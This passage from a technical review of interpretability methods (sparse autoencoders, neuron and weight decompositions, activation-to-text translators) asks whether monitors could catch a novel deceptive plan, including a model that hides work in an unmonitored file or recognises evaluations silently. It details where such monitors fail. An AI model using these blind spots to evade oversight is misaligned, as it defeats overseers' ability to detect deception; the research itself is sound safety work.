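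The unstable latents differed between runs, but they occupied nearly the same subspace each time. A subspace is the set of all activations that can be built by combining a group of directions. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane and each run learned a different set.

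In this example a true list exists, yet the SAEs trained from different seeds still learn different features, so such differences do not show that a model has no fixed features. But a list that no method can recover is hardly more useful to an auditor than no list. A stable subspace is also of limited help. By one measure, the unstable latents filled about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, so learning that a new plan lies among them would rule out little. The tests of importance also used averages over ordinary text, so they could rate a latent as unimportant even if it mattered greatly in one rare plan.

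Some of the instability depends on the SAE's design. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83 to 86 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for the main TopK design. Pooling latents from several runs, keeping the most stable ones and briefly retraining them produced a more stable dictionary that explained about as much variance as the original. But Paulo and Belrose had found that rare latents are the least likely to recur, so a dictionary built this way may omit exactly the latents needed to describe a new behaviour.

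### When two latents count as the same

The figures for overlap also depend on what counts as a match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare latents by their directions, by when they fire and by their effects on the model's output. These measures can disagree completely. They proved that two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or have directions at right angles and always fire in proportion. The similarity in firing is

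ρ = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])

where hⱼ and hₖ are the strengths of the two latents and E is the average over a set of texts.

Suppose one SAE has a single latent for something and another SAE splits it among three latents, all with the same direction and each covering a third of the original's average squared strength. Each of the three has a ρ of √(1/3), or about 0.58, with the original, so none would pass a threshold of 0.7, although together they cover the original completely. A one-to-one comparison of directions would match one of the three and count the other two as missing.

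Suvorikova and colleagues therefore let a latent partly match several others, with matches weighted by average squared strength, which they call energy. In one of two SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, a latent responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99 per cent of its energy was matched to a single latent in the other SAE, but that matched energy made up only 55 per cent of the second latent's total. On this measure, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the two latents are the same feature.

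Partial matching gives a fairer comparison, but SAEs still disagree under it. In GPT-2 and two other small models, the weakest latents held about 10 per cent of the energy but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the mismatch between SAEs. In the tiny story model, the mismatch was slightly greater for stories about families than for stories about animals. Because the mismatch can vary with the text, two dictionaries that agree fairly well on ordinary text could disagree more about an episode of deception. Suvorikova and colleagues add that even closely matched latents may differ in meaning or in their effect on the output.

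### If the decomposition is not the model's own

If the sceptics are right, a new state can still be decomposed in any large dictionary, often into a few latents with readable labels. But another dictionary may describe the same activation differently and reconstruct it just as well. Whether a new plan "decomposes into known latents" would then depend on the choice of dictionary and would not be a fact about the model itself.

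If there were no fixed list of features, findings that something is present would still hold, but findings that something is absent would not. If removing a latent's direction makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, that direction affects the model's behaviour whether or not it belongs to a unique list. But if no deception latent activated, that would show only that this dictionary has no latent that responds to what the model is doing. Smith therefore regards directions as more useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour than for guaranteeing that there are none.

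Researchers can check how much a description depends on the dictionary by training several SAEs with different seeds and designs and applying them all to the same episode. If the descriptions differ, changing the model's activations along the competing directions may show which directions affect its behaviour. Agreement makes the description more trustworthy, but these SAEs all represent an activation as a sparse sum of fixed directions, so they could all miss a plan that the model represents in some other way.

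## Descriptions that do not depend on a learned list of features

An SAE learns its dictionary from a sample of activations, so the dictionary can lack a direction that the model uses. Describing the model's thinking in terms of its own neurons or weights avoids that gap, because researchers already know those parts exactly. Another approach uses no list and translates activations into ordinary language. How well each approach would capture a new deceptive plan depends on whether its description can leave anything out, and on whether researchers still have to learn what the description means from samples of familiar text.

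### Neurons as an exact description

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The neurons are the entries of a vector inside the MLP. Every neuron has a fixed output direction, and the MLP's output is

m = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ + b

Here the h's are the neurons' values on the current token, the d's are their output directions, and b is a constant offset that some models omit. The equation holds exactly for every input, including unusual ones.

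Any large dictionary can also rebuild any activation exactly if it uses enough latents, so exactness alone means little. But the model itself computes the h's, so there are no other sums to choose between and no encoder that could select the wrong terms. The sum does not cover attention, whose output the model adds to the same running activation.

A sum of thousands of terms is useful only if a few of them matter. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". Their score was how strongly the model preferred the right verb to the wrong one. They kept a small set of neurons, replaced all the others with their average values, and calculated

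faithfulness = (score with the set − score with no neurons) / (score of the full model − score with no neurons)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the set accounts for all of the preference. A set of about 200 neurons had a faithfulness close to 1, and replacing only those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. Sets of SAE latents had to be about as large to reach similar faithfulness, and they could include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra, unreadable unit.

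Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the entries of m instead of the h's, which made the sets about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also used a better estimate of each neuron's influence, called RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for each input.

Researchers could compute such an estimate for a single new episode without training anything on similar ones. The results also held without a paired sentence for comparison, which matters because a new plan may have no obvious counterpart. But verb agreement occurs in almost every English sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that a rare plan would involve equally few neurons.

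The number of neurons needed per token also grows with the size of the model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for each token, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This model sends each token through a few of its many MLPs, and the 4,096 neurons are those in the chosen MLPs. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same level. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

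Even 320 neurons per token add up to 3.2 million values per layer over a 10,000-token task. Dropping the weak neurons also brings back an unexplained remainder. Its average effect on ordinary text is small, but it could be larger in an unusual plan. Unlike an SAE's reconstruction error, this remainder consists of known neurons that a researcher can examine.

### What the neurons mean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. The two sides can have different meanings because a neuron with a negative value pushes against its output direction. Until recently, most researchers thought that neurons were too muddled to interpret. In 2023, a project that Cammarata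 had started at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable.

The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent come from different models and tools, and Mowshowitz warns against comparing them directly. In GPT-2 XL itself, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons, according to the Hindustan Times. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports Nanda's objection that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Cammarata accepts that the share depends on how many weak firings one counts and what one treats as a single thing.

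According to Cammarata, most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron starts responding to related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection makes sense in hindsight, but someone who had seen only the first two cases would be unlikely to predict the third. An auditor trying to predict when a neuron will fire in a new situation has the same difficulty.

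Tigges and colleagues tested more directly whether descriptions can predict when neurons fire. They used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron. Given only that description, a language model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

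This is good evidence that a description can hold beyond the sample that produced it. However, the new text was written to fit the description, so the test doesn't show whether the neuron also responds to text that doesn't fit. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A smaller sample could easily have missed the response to tornadoes.

Interpreting a neuron by what it adds to the model relies less on the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John". It does so in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a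 neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

A neuron's output direction is fixed in the weights, so it stays the same even when the model produces a plan that nobody has seen. This makes it a firmer basis for interpretation than the examples that activate the neuron most, but it doesn't fully explain the neuron's purpose. A researcher who knows that a neuron adds "John" still can't tell from that whether the model was thinking about passwords or the Bible.

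Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found some evidence that new behaviour uses old neurons. They compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions. Researchers had planted faults in the fine-tuned models, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular cue sets off. The fine-tuning reused functions that the neurons already had, and examining them helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. This supports the optimistic view, although planted faults may be simpler than plans that a model forms by itself. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

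### Splitting the weights

Neurons may still be the wrong pieces, since one mechanism can involve many neurons and one neuron can take part in many mechanisms. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves, by writing a weight matrix W as a sum of simpler matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component measures how far an input points along its v and writes that amount along its u. Suppose that u₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0, 1) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). For the input (0, 1), the first component contributes nothing and the second contributes (0, 0.8), so the first is not needed. For the input (−3, 5), they contribute (−3, 0) and (0, 2.2). For any input, the sum of the contributions is exactly the output of W.

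A model's weights do not change while it works on a task, so even an unprecedented plan has to come from the same components, as does any structure the model builds during a conversation, such as the word grid. An auditor who understood every component on every possible input would understand all the machinery that any plan could use. Fixed weights limit the model's plans only loosely, because the same components can compute an enormous number of things, and the model also reads files and tool outputs whose contents are not in its weights.

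W can be split in endlessly many ways, so a method needs some rule for choosing. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), asks for components that are simple, that add up to the original weights, and of which each input needs only a few. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the approach more stable in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. For each input, their method estimates the importance g of every component, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the component by

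g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 gets a random weight. Training keeps the g's as low as it can without letting the random weights change the model's output much. Both papers recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, which is a long way from finding the parts of a deceptive plan in a large language model.

This method also depends on the sampled inputs, because they determine which components count as necessary. The components must add up to W, so they include even mechanisms that the sample never uses. But training does not separate such a mechanism from other unused weights, so it may be scattered over several components or mixed with something unrelated.

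### Translating activations into text

Latents and neurons both give a researcher a list of separate items, which is a poor format for a relation such as who is deceiving whom. A sentence can state it directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to translate activations into sentences and back. One copy, V, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

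loss = ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

averaged over activations from text similar to the model's pretraining data. Without preparation, V writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Both copies therefore start by learning from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and further training raises the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent.

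Like an SAE, this method leaves part of the activation unexplained. It also depends on sampled text, both for the summaries and for the later training. As Anthropic acknowledges, nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, even if some of their details are false.

Some details in a translation are false. For a text about a dynasty, the translation might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false details usually fit the general theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. This is reassuring for familiar subjects, but the translation of a new kind of plan might plausibly describe a more familiar plan instead.

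The best evidence for the method comes from checks that don't rely on the translations. In the couplet about the carrot, translations for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits to the rest of the description, used R to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The edit changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The translations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which only the prompts had been translated into English.

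Translations can also reveal suspicions that a model does not express. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, they showed Opus 4.6 recognising a test more than 5 per cent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them the model almost never mentioned it. In an auditing exercise, AI agents with access to translations were better at working out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. They could succeed even though neither they nor the translator had seen the data that caused the misbehaviour. This is fairly strong evidence that the method works on some behaviour outside its training sample, although ordinary language easily describes both recognising a test and following a planted goal.

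Anthropic has since moved its interpretability work in this direction. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's parts and how they interact, which has proved difficult. It now prioritises work that could help safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

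### Known parts in new roles

With neurons or weights, a researcher can have a complete list of parts and still not know what a part will do in a new situation. Nanda's example of neurons for pointed objects and socks makes this point, and a little arithmetic shows how it can happen. Suppose that neuron A fires on mentions of an inspection and neuron B on unfinished work, and that a neuron C in the next layer has the value

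C = ReLU(A + B − 1.5)

| A | B | C | C after removing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If neurons A and B never fire together in the sampled text, neuron C never fires either, and researchers have no examples to label it from. Removing A does not change C in that sample, so A appears unrelated to it. In the new plan, A and B fire together and C depends on both. All three neurons were on the list from the start, but nobody had seen A affect C.

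A researcher who has a record of the episode can discover the role by removing A and rerunning the model, but a monitor that has to act while the model is working can use only what researchers learned beforehand. It could raise an alarm whenever a normally silent neuron fires, but an unfamiliar, harmless task might also trigger it.

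## Tests on new combinations of known features

If a new state only combines known features in a new way, a dictionary should describe it even if the dictionary's training data lacked that combination. Researchers can test this with a compositional shift, in which every feature appears in the training data but certain combinations appear only in the test data. A failure then can't be due to a feature that was missing from training.

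The clearest tests use artificial activations, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check results against. Barin-Pacela and colleagues made their activations by adding known directions, so the linear representation hypothesis held exactly.

### A pair missing from training

The simplest version has three features, with at most two active at once. The training data include features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together. The test data include features 1 and 3 together. The task is to tell whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5.

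Since feature 1 always comes with feature 2 in training, a classifier can get every training case right without isolating feature 1. The three directions from the first worked example, 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, show how this goes wrong. For an activation (a, b), only one linear rule is right on all the training data. It answers yes if

a + 0.58b > 0.5

| Features present | Activation | Score | Answer |
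|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 0.8 and 2 at 0.4 (training) | (0.6, 0.35) | 0.8 | Yes, correct |
| 2 at 0.8 and 3 at 0.4 (training) | (−0.6, 0.35) | −0.4 | No, correct |
| 1 at 0.8 and 3 at 0.4 (withheld) | (0.6, −0.35) | 0.4 | No, wrong |

Feature 3 lowers the score. This causes no errors in training, because feature 3 occurs only when feature 1 is absent and the answer is already no. In the withheld pair, it offsets feature 1. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule misses three quarters of the withheld cases in which feature 1 is above 0.5 and gives no false positives.

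Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 represent false statements, games and overseers, respectively. A monitor trained on lies told in games, and on games that involve overseers, would miss most lies told to overseers.

The correct features and strengths can still be recovered from the activation. If at most two features are active and their strengths are positive, only features 1 and 3 at strengths 0.8 and 0.4 can produce (0.6, −0.35). A method that searches for a sparse sum of features equal to each activation will find them, whether or not that pair occurred in training.

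### How many dimensions sparse recovery needs

Compressed sensing is the mathematical theory of when such a search works. It deals with recovering a long list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries, given that most entries are zero. For n possible features with k active at once, and ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear search needs about

k ln(n/k)

dimensions. A bound proved by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng shows that linear readings need about

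(k² / ln k) × ln(n/k)

With a million concepts and 100 active, the first formula gives 100 × 9.2, or about 920 dimensions, and the second gives about 20,000. Many language models have activations of around 4,096 dimensions, enough for the search but far too few for linear readings.

These figures are rough. In experiments with 50 to 200 features, recovery became reliable at about twice the number of dimensions given by the first formula, which would mean about 1,840 dimensions for the million concepts. The theory also works best for directions that are close to random, unlike a model's. Bricken and colleagues' earlier concern applies here too, since a search might recover features that the model's own next layer cannot read.

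Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a standard search algorithm called FISTA. It looks for the strengths z that minimise

½‖x − Wz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

for a single activation x and fixed directions W. It starts with every strength at zero, changes all of them slightly to reduce the error, shrinks them a little, sets the smallest to zero and repeats, typically 100 to 300 times. A feature that it wrongly activates early on can drop out later. An SAE's encoder makes its choice in a single pass, using weights fitted to the combinations in its training data.

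### Which part of the SAE fails

The larger experiments had between 50 and 10,000 features, with ten active at a time. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test. A classifier again had to tell whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5, which guessing would get right half the time.

Sparse coding with the true directions led to the right answer in about 97 per cent of withheld cases at every size. The strengths it found also closely matched the true ones, although the paper gives the lowest correlation as 0.95 in its results and 0.83 in its conclusion. The withheld combinations are therefore recoverable, so superposition can't explain a method's failure on them.

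In practice, a method has to learn the directions first. Classical dictionary learning alternates between finding strengths by sparse coding and adjusting the directions to reduce the remaining error. With up to 500 features, it reached 92 per cent on the withheld combinations, against 83 per cent for a linear classifier on the raw activations. It lost this advantage in larger systems. The paper gives the limit as 500 features in one place and 1,000 in another, but in both accounts the method had failed by 10,000 features, where the strengths it found had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true ones.

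Classifiers that used SAE latents did not consistently outperform classifiers on raw activations at any size. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAEs' learned vectors and replaced their encoders with sparse coding. The correlation between the recovered and true feature strengths stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. The learned vectors had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, so a better search among them could not help much. The results for 5,000 features show that the choice of latents was also poor.

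| SAE design | Latents active | Share that were correct | Correct latents out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 120 | 0.9% | about 1 |
| JumpReLU | about 300 | 0.5% | about 1.5 |
| TopK | about 10 | 3% | about 0.3 |

Random choices would be correct 0.2 per cent of the time, so these SAEs did only slightly better than chance.

TopK did much better in small systems. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and sparse coding with those directions gave a correlation of 0.87 on withheld combinations. According to the main text, this advantage disappears at larger sizes, although one figure caption gives a cosine similarity above 0.9 at all sizes.

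A more powerful encoder made the failure on new combinations easier to see. In the three-feature version, an SAE whose encoder had an extra layer of 256 units was nearly perfect on the training pairs but completely wrong on the withheld pair, because it assigned every activation to a pair it had seen in training. This would be a bad failure in a monitor, because someone reading the latents of a new plan would find a coherent description of an old one.

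Still, much of the SAEs' failure has little to do with new combinations. Even on familiar combinations, the feature strengths they inferred had correlations of only 0.2 to 0.5 with the true ones, so they had not learned the features. The training sets were also small. The main comparison used 5,000 activations, so each feature occurred about 100 times in the system with 500 features and about five times in the one with 10,000. That alone might explain why learning failed in the large systems. It is a less convincing explanation for the system with 100 features, where the SAEs' correlations levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45, or fell, as the training set grew to 100,000 activations.

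### True features recovered and variance explained

In *SynthSAEBench*, the artificial benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SAEs learn from far more data. Each trains on 200 million activations, in which even the rarest features occur about 100,000 times. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, and each SAE has 4,096 latents. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if a general one such as "dog" does.

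The SAEs did much better under these conditions, with the best design reaching an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines precision (how often the feature is present when its latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present), and a perfect score is 1. Supervised linear classifiers scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the SAEs still missed information that a simple method could extract. The SAE score also leaves out features that have no latent, which make up at least three quarters of the total.

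Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance, but Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite explaining relatively little variance. Matching pursuit, the design that exploited noise from superposition, chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution from the activation before choosing the next. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few latents must also be able to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

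Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave their 3,200 artificial features unequal frequencies, from about three in a million activations to 6 per cent. All four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. They also ran the same designs on *SynthSAEBench* with their own training settings. The table shows the variance explained and the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes only the average number of active latents.

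| Design | Variance explained, 20 latents active | Average cosine | Variance explained, 100 latents active | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 | 89% | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 80% | 0.32 | 89% | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 | 84% | 0.38 |

TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 explain almost the same amount of variance, but TopK's directions are clearly closer to the true ones. Matryoshka ranks last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, so the ranking evidently depends on the training settings and on how one measures recovery. TopK's lead may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with partly random components remained competitive with fully trained ones, as was true of other designs.

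Neither benchmark deliberately withholds combinations. But with 34 of 16,384 features active, almost every test activation contains a set of features that never occurred in training, and the better SAEs handle these sets fairly well. This supports the recombination view for ordinary novelty, where each pair of features has probably occurred together before and only the full set is new. The harder case is a feature that appeared in training only alongside the same kinds of features, as in the split by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. A dictionary trained on staged deceptions would face this case the first time a model deceived someone for real.

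### Language models and images

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried sparse coding on real activations from eight text-classification datasets, on subjects such as professions, product reviews, programming languages and news topics. They trained classifiers on the feature strengths from each method.

| Model | Classical dictionary learning | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 92.4% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
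| Gemma 2 2B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 95.6% |

The main achievement is that sparse coding still worked with 16,384 latents. The ranking of the two methods is consistent with the artificial experiments, but the test texts resembled the training texts. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so these results can't show how well either method works under a compositional shift in a language model.

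The margins are also small. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran standard SAE measures five times each on the same unchanged SAE. For measures that train classifiers on a few latents, a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a different classifier and averaged three runs, but their lead of 0.2 points on Pythia is still weak evidence. Chanin also found that two other popular measures, which check how removing latents affects classifiers, can get worse as an SAE trains. Better scores on such measures would therefore be weak evidence about new combinations.

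Someone could build the missing benchmark by choosing two concepts, removing every passage that contains both from an SAE's training text, and testing the SAE on the removed passages. The combination would then be new to the dictionary but not to the model, which is the most important case for judging what a dictionary contains. The main difficulty would be finding every such passage in billions of tokens.

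The most encouraging result with withheld combinations comes from image generation. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) studied the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model that turns written prompts into pictures. They specified the concepts in advance, such as hair colours, eye colours, poses and places, and gave each a block of ten numbers. A concept's block holds the same learned values in every prompt where the concept appears, and zeros otherwise. Using about 1,500 prompts, they trained these values together with a decoder that turns them back into the encoder's output.

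The training prompts included no blond, blue-eyed characters in certain scenes, such as on horseback across a plain. El Harzli and colleagues took brown-haired characters in those scenes, replaced the block for brown hair with the block for blond hair, and generated new pictures. In more than 50 images they inspected, the hair colour changed correctly every time, though other details sometimes changed too.

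This result shows that directions learned from some combinations can produce other combinations, at least for hair colour, which El Harzli and colleagues concede may be an easy case. But the experiment builds an activation from known concepts, whereas an auditor has to find the concepts in an unexplained activation and can't name the parts of an unknown plan in advance.

### Sets of latents that change with context

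A researcher reading a plan from several latents also needs each one to keep firing when the others are active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this with ordinary phrases in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. If latents stand for separate concepts, putting "yellow" before "shovel" should add latents for yellow and keep those for shovel active.

They built 200 series of phrases by putting up to five adjectives before a noun in a sentence of the form "This is a shovel", and recorded which latents fired on the noun. They then calculated

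lost share = (latents active on the plain noun but not in the longer phrase) / (latents active on the plain noun)

The lost share was typically between 20 and 60 per cent. It rose with each added adjective and was often higher in deeper layers. Results were broadly similar across several SAE designs and across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Some of this loss may be correct. A latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should stop firing when an adjective comes between the two words, and the lost latents had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that stayed. A TopK SAE also has to drop old latents to make room for new ones. But the phrases were everyday English, so the instability doesn't require anything new.

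Bolik and colleagues also checked whether the information was gone. When they applied the same SAE to earlier layers, about 60 per cent of the lost latents were active in the middle of the network, usually on the noun itself. At the layer where these latents disappeared, about 80 per cent scored close to the firing threshold on the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. The model may therefore have used the concept in earlier layers before it faded. A monitor that reads only one layer would miss the concept, but one that also checked earlier layers or scores just below the threshold might detect it.

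On artificial data, sufficiently wide SAEs passed the same kind of test. When two known features were active together, the latents that fired were nearly the union of those that fired for each feature alone. The instability in real models is therefore not inherent in SAEs. Either the SAEs have not found the right directions, or the model does not build the meaning of a phrase by adding up the meanings of its words.

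For a monitor, the losses multiply. Suppose it raises an alarm only if three latents fire together, for a false statement, a guess about checks and an intention to wait. If each stays active with a probability of 0.6 when the others join in, and the three are independent, all of them fire in only

0.6³ ≈ 22 per cent

of the cases that should set off the alarm. With a probability of 0.8, the figure is 51 per cent. The real rates for such latents are unknown, but a monitor that adds up partial evidence would be safer than one that requires the complete set.

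Comparing whole sets of latents has no clear advantage over comparing raw activations. When Bolik and colleagues grouped words by how many latents they shared, the groups matched human categories such as birds slightly less well than groups based on raw activations. A researcher who wants to find the familiar episode most like a new one may therefore gain little from using latents.

### What a set of latents leaves out about relations

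The artificial activations in these experiments are plain sums that don't represent who does what to whom, so even perfect recovery would not test relations. The blocks for images have the same limitation. For a picture of two people, the code can list blond hair, brown hair, blue eyes and black eyes, but it stays the same if the two people swap eye colours.

Suppose a model keeps track of three files, one that its overseers monitor, one that they don't and one that is unfinished. A set of latents for the three files and the three properties is consistent with 3! = 6 ways of pairing them. With ten files and ten properties, there are about 3.6 million. If the model plans to hide something in the unmonitored file, the set doesn't identify that file, which is the information an auditor most needs.

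An SAE produces a separate list of latents for each token, so if the latent for "unmonitored" fires on the name of one file and not on the others, the researcher knows which file it describes. Pooling latents over a whole passage loses this information. Even the separate lists may not be enough where the model decides which file to change, because a single activation there may contain information about all the files.

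How much a researcher can learn from the latents depends on how the model binds entities to their properties. If the model uses shared tags, as in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, and the dictionary has latents for those tags, the model can represent a new pairing without a new direction. A researcher can recover the pairing by finding the tokens whose tags match.

Paul Smolensky's 1990 scheme of multiplying items by roles, which McCoy and colleagues tested on trained models, is harder on a dictionary. A hundred items and a hundred roles are only 200 ingredients, but they make 10,000 pairs, each with its own direction. An SAE's decoder can add latents but can't multiply them, so it needs a latent for each pair or has to approximate the missing ones. The cosine between two pairs, before the final reshaping by W, is

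cos(f₁ ⊗ r₁, f₂ ⊗ r₂) = cos(f₁, f₂) × cos(r₁, r₂)

If the vectors for the roles of deceiver and deceived are at right angles, the second factor is zero whenever the role changes. A latent for the overseer as deceiver then reads zero when the overseer is being deceived, even though the model represents both the party and the role.

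## Feature splitting and absorption, and whether a known feature fires in a new case

A general deception latent could help describe a new deceptive plan that no narrower latent fits, but only if the dictionary has such a latent and it fires on the plan. As dictionaries grow, general latents often split into narrow ones, and the general ones that remain can stop firing on cases their labels plainly cover.

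### How a general latent breaks up

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrower latents in place of one broad one. The smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Because a letter has only two cases, a researcher can find both latents and monitor them together. But nobody has a complete list of the kinds of deception, so a researcher could not be sure of having found all the pieces of a split "deception" latent.

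### The latent that missed "short"

In feature absorption, a general latent remains in the dictionary and its label looks right, but it fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent fires on instead. Chanin and colleagues studied this with spelling because the correct answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations and picked the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the classifier's.

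The classifiers did better than the latents of every SAE. Letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 rarely fired by mistake but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 missed few words but often fired on the wrong ones.

A general latent fired on most tokens that start with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" classifier, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the general latent usually did, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's answer far more than removing any other, and this effect disappeared when the researchers first took the "starts with S" part out of its direction. The dictionary therefore still captured the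 first letter of "short", but in a latent whose label didn't mention it.

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues calculated

absorption rate = (tokens with absorption) / (tokens that the classifier gets right)

They counted a token as a case of absorption if the classifier got it right, none of the general latents for the letter fired, and a single other latent, pointing partly in the classifier's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably undercounts absorption, since it excludes cases where the general latent fires weakly or where several latents share its role.

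### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose a model has a general feature for deception, with direction w₁, and a specific one for made-up sources, with direction w₂. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles, both features have strength 1 when present, and the specific feature never occurs without the general one. The activation is then w₁ + w₂ for made-up sources and w₁ for other deceptions.

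| Activation | Dictionary with w₁ and w₂ | Dictionary with w₁ and w₁ + w₂ |
|---|---|---|
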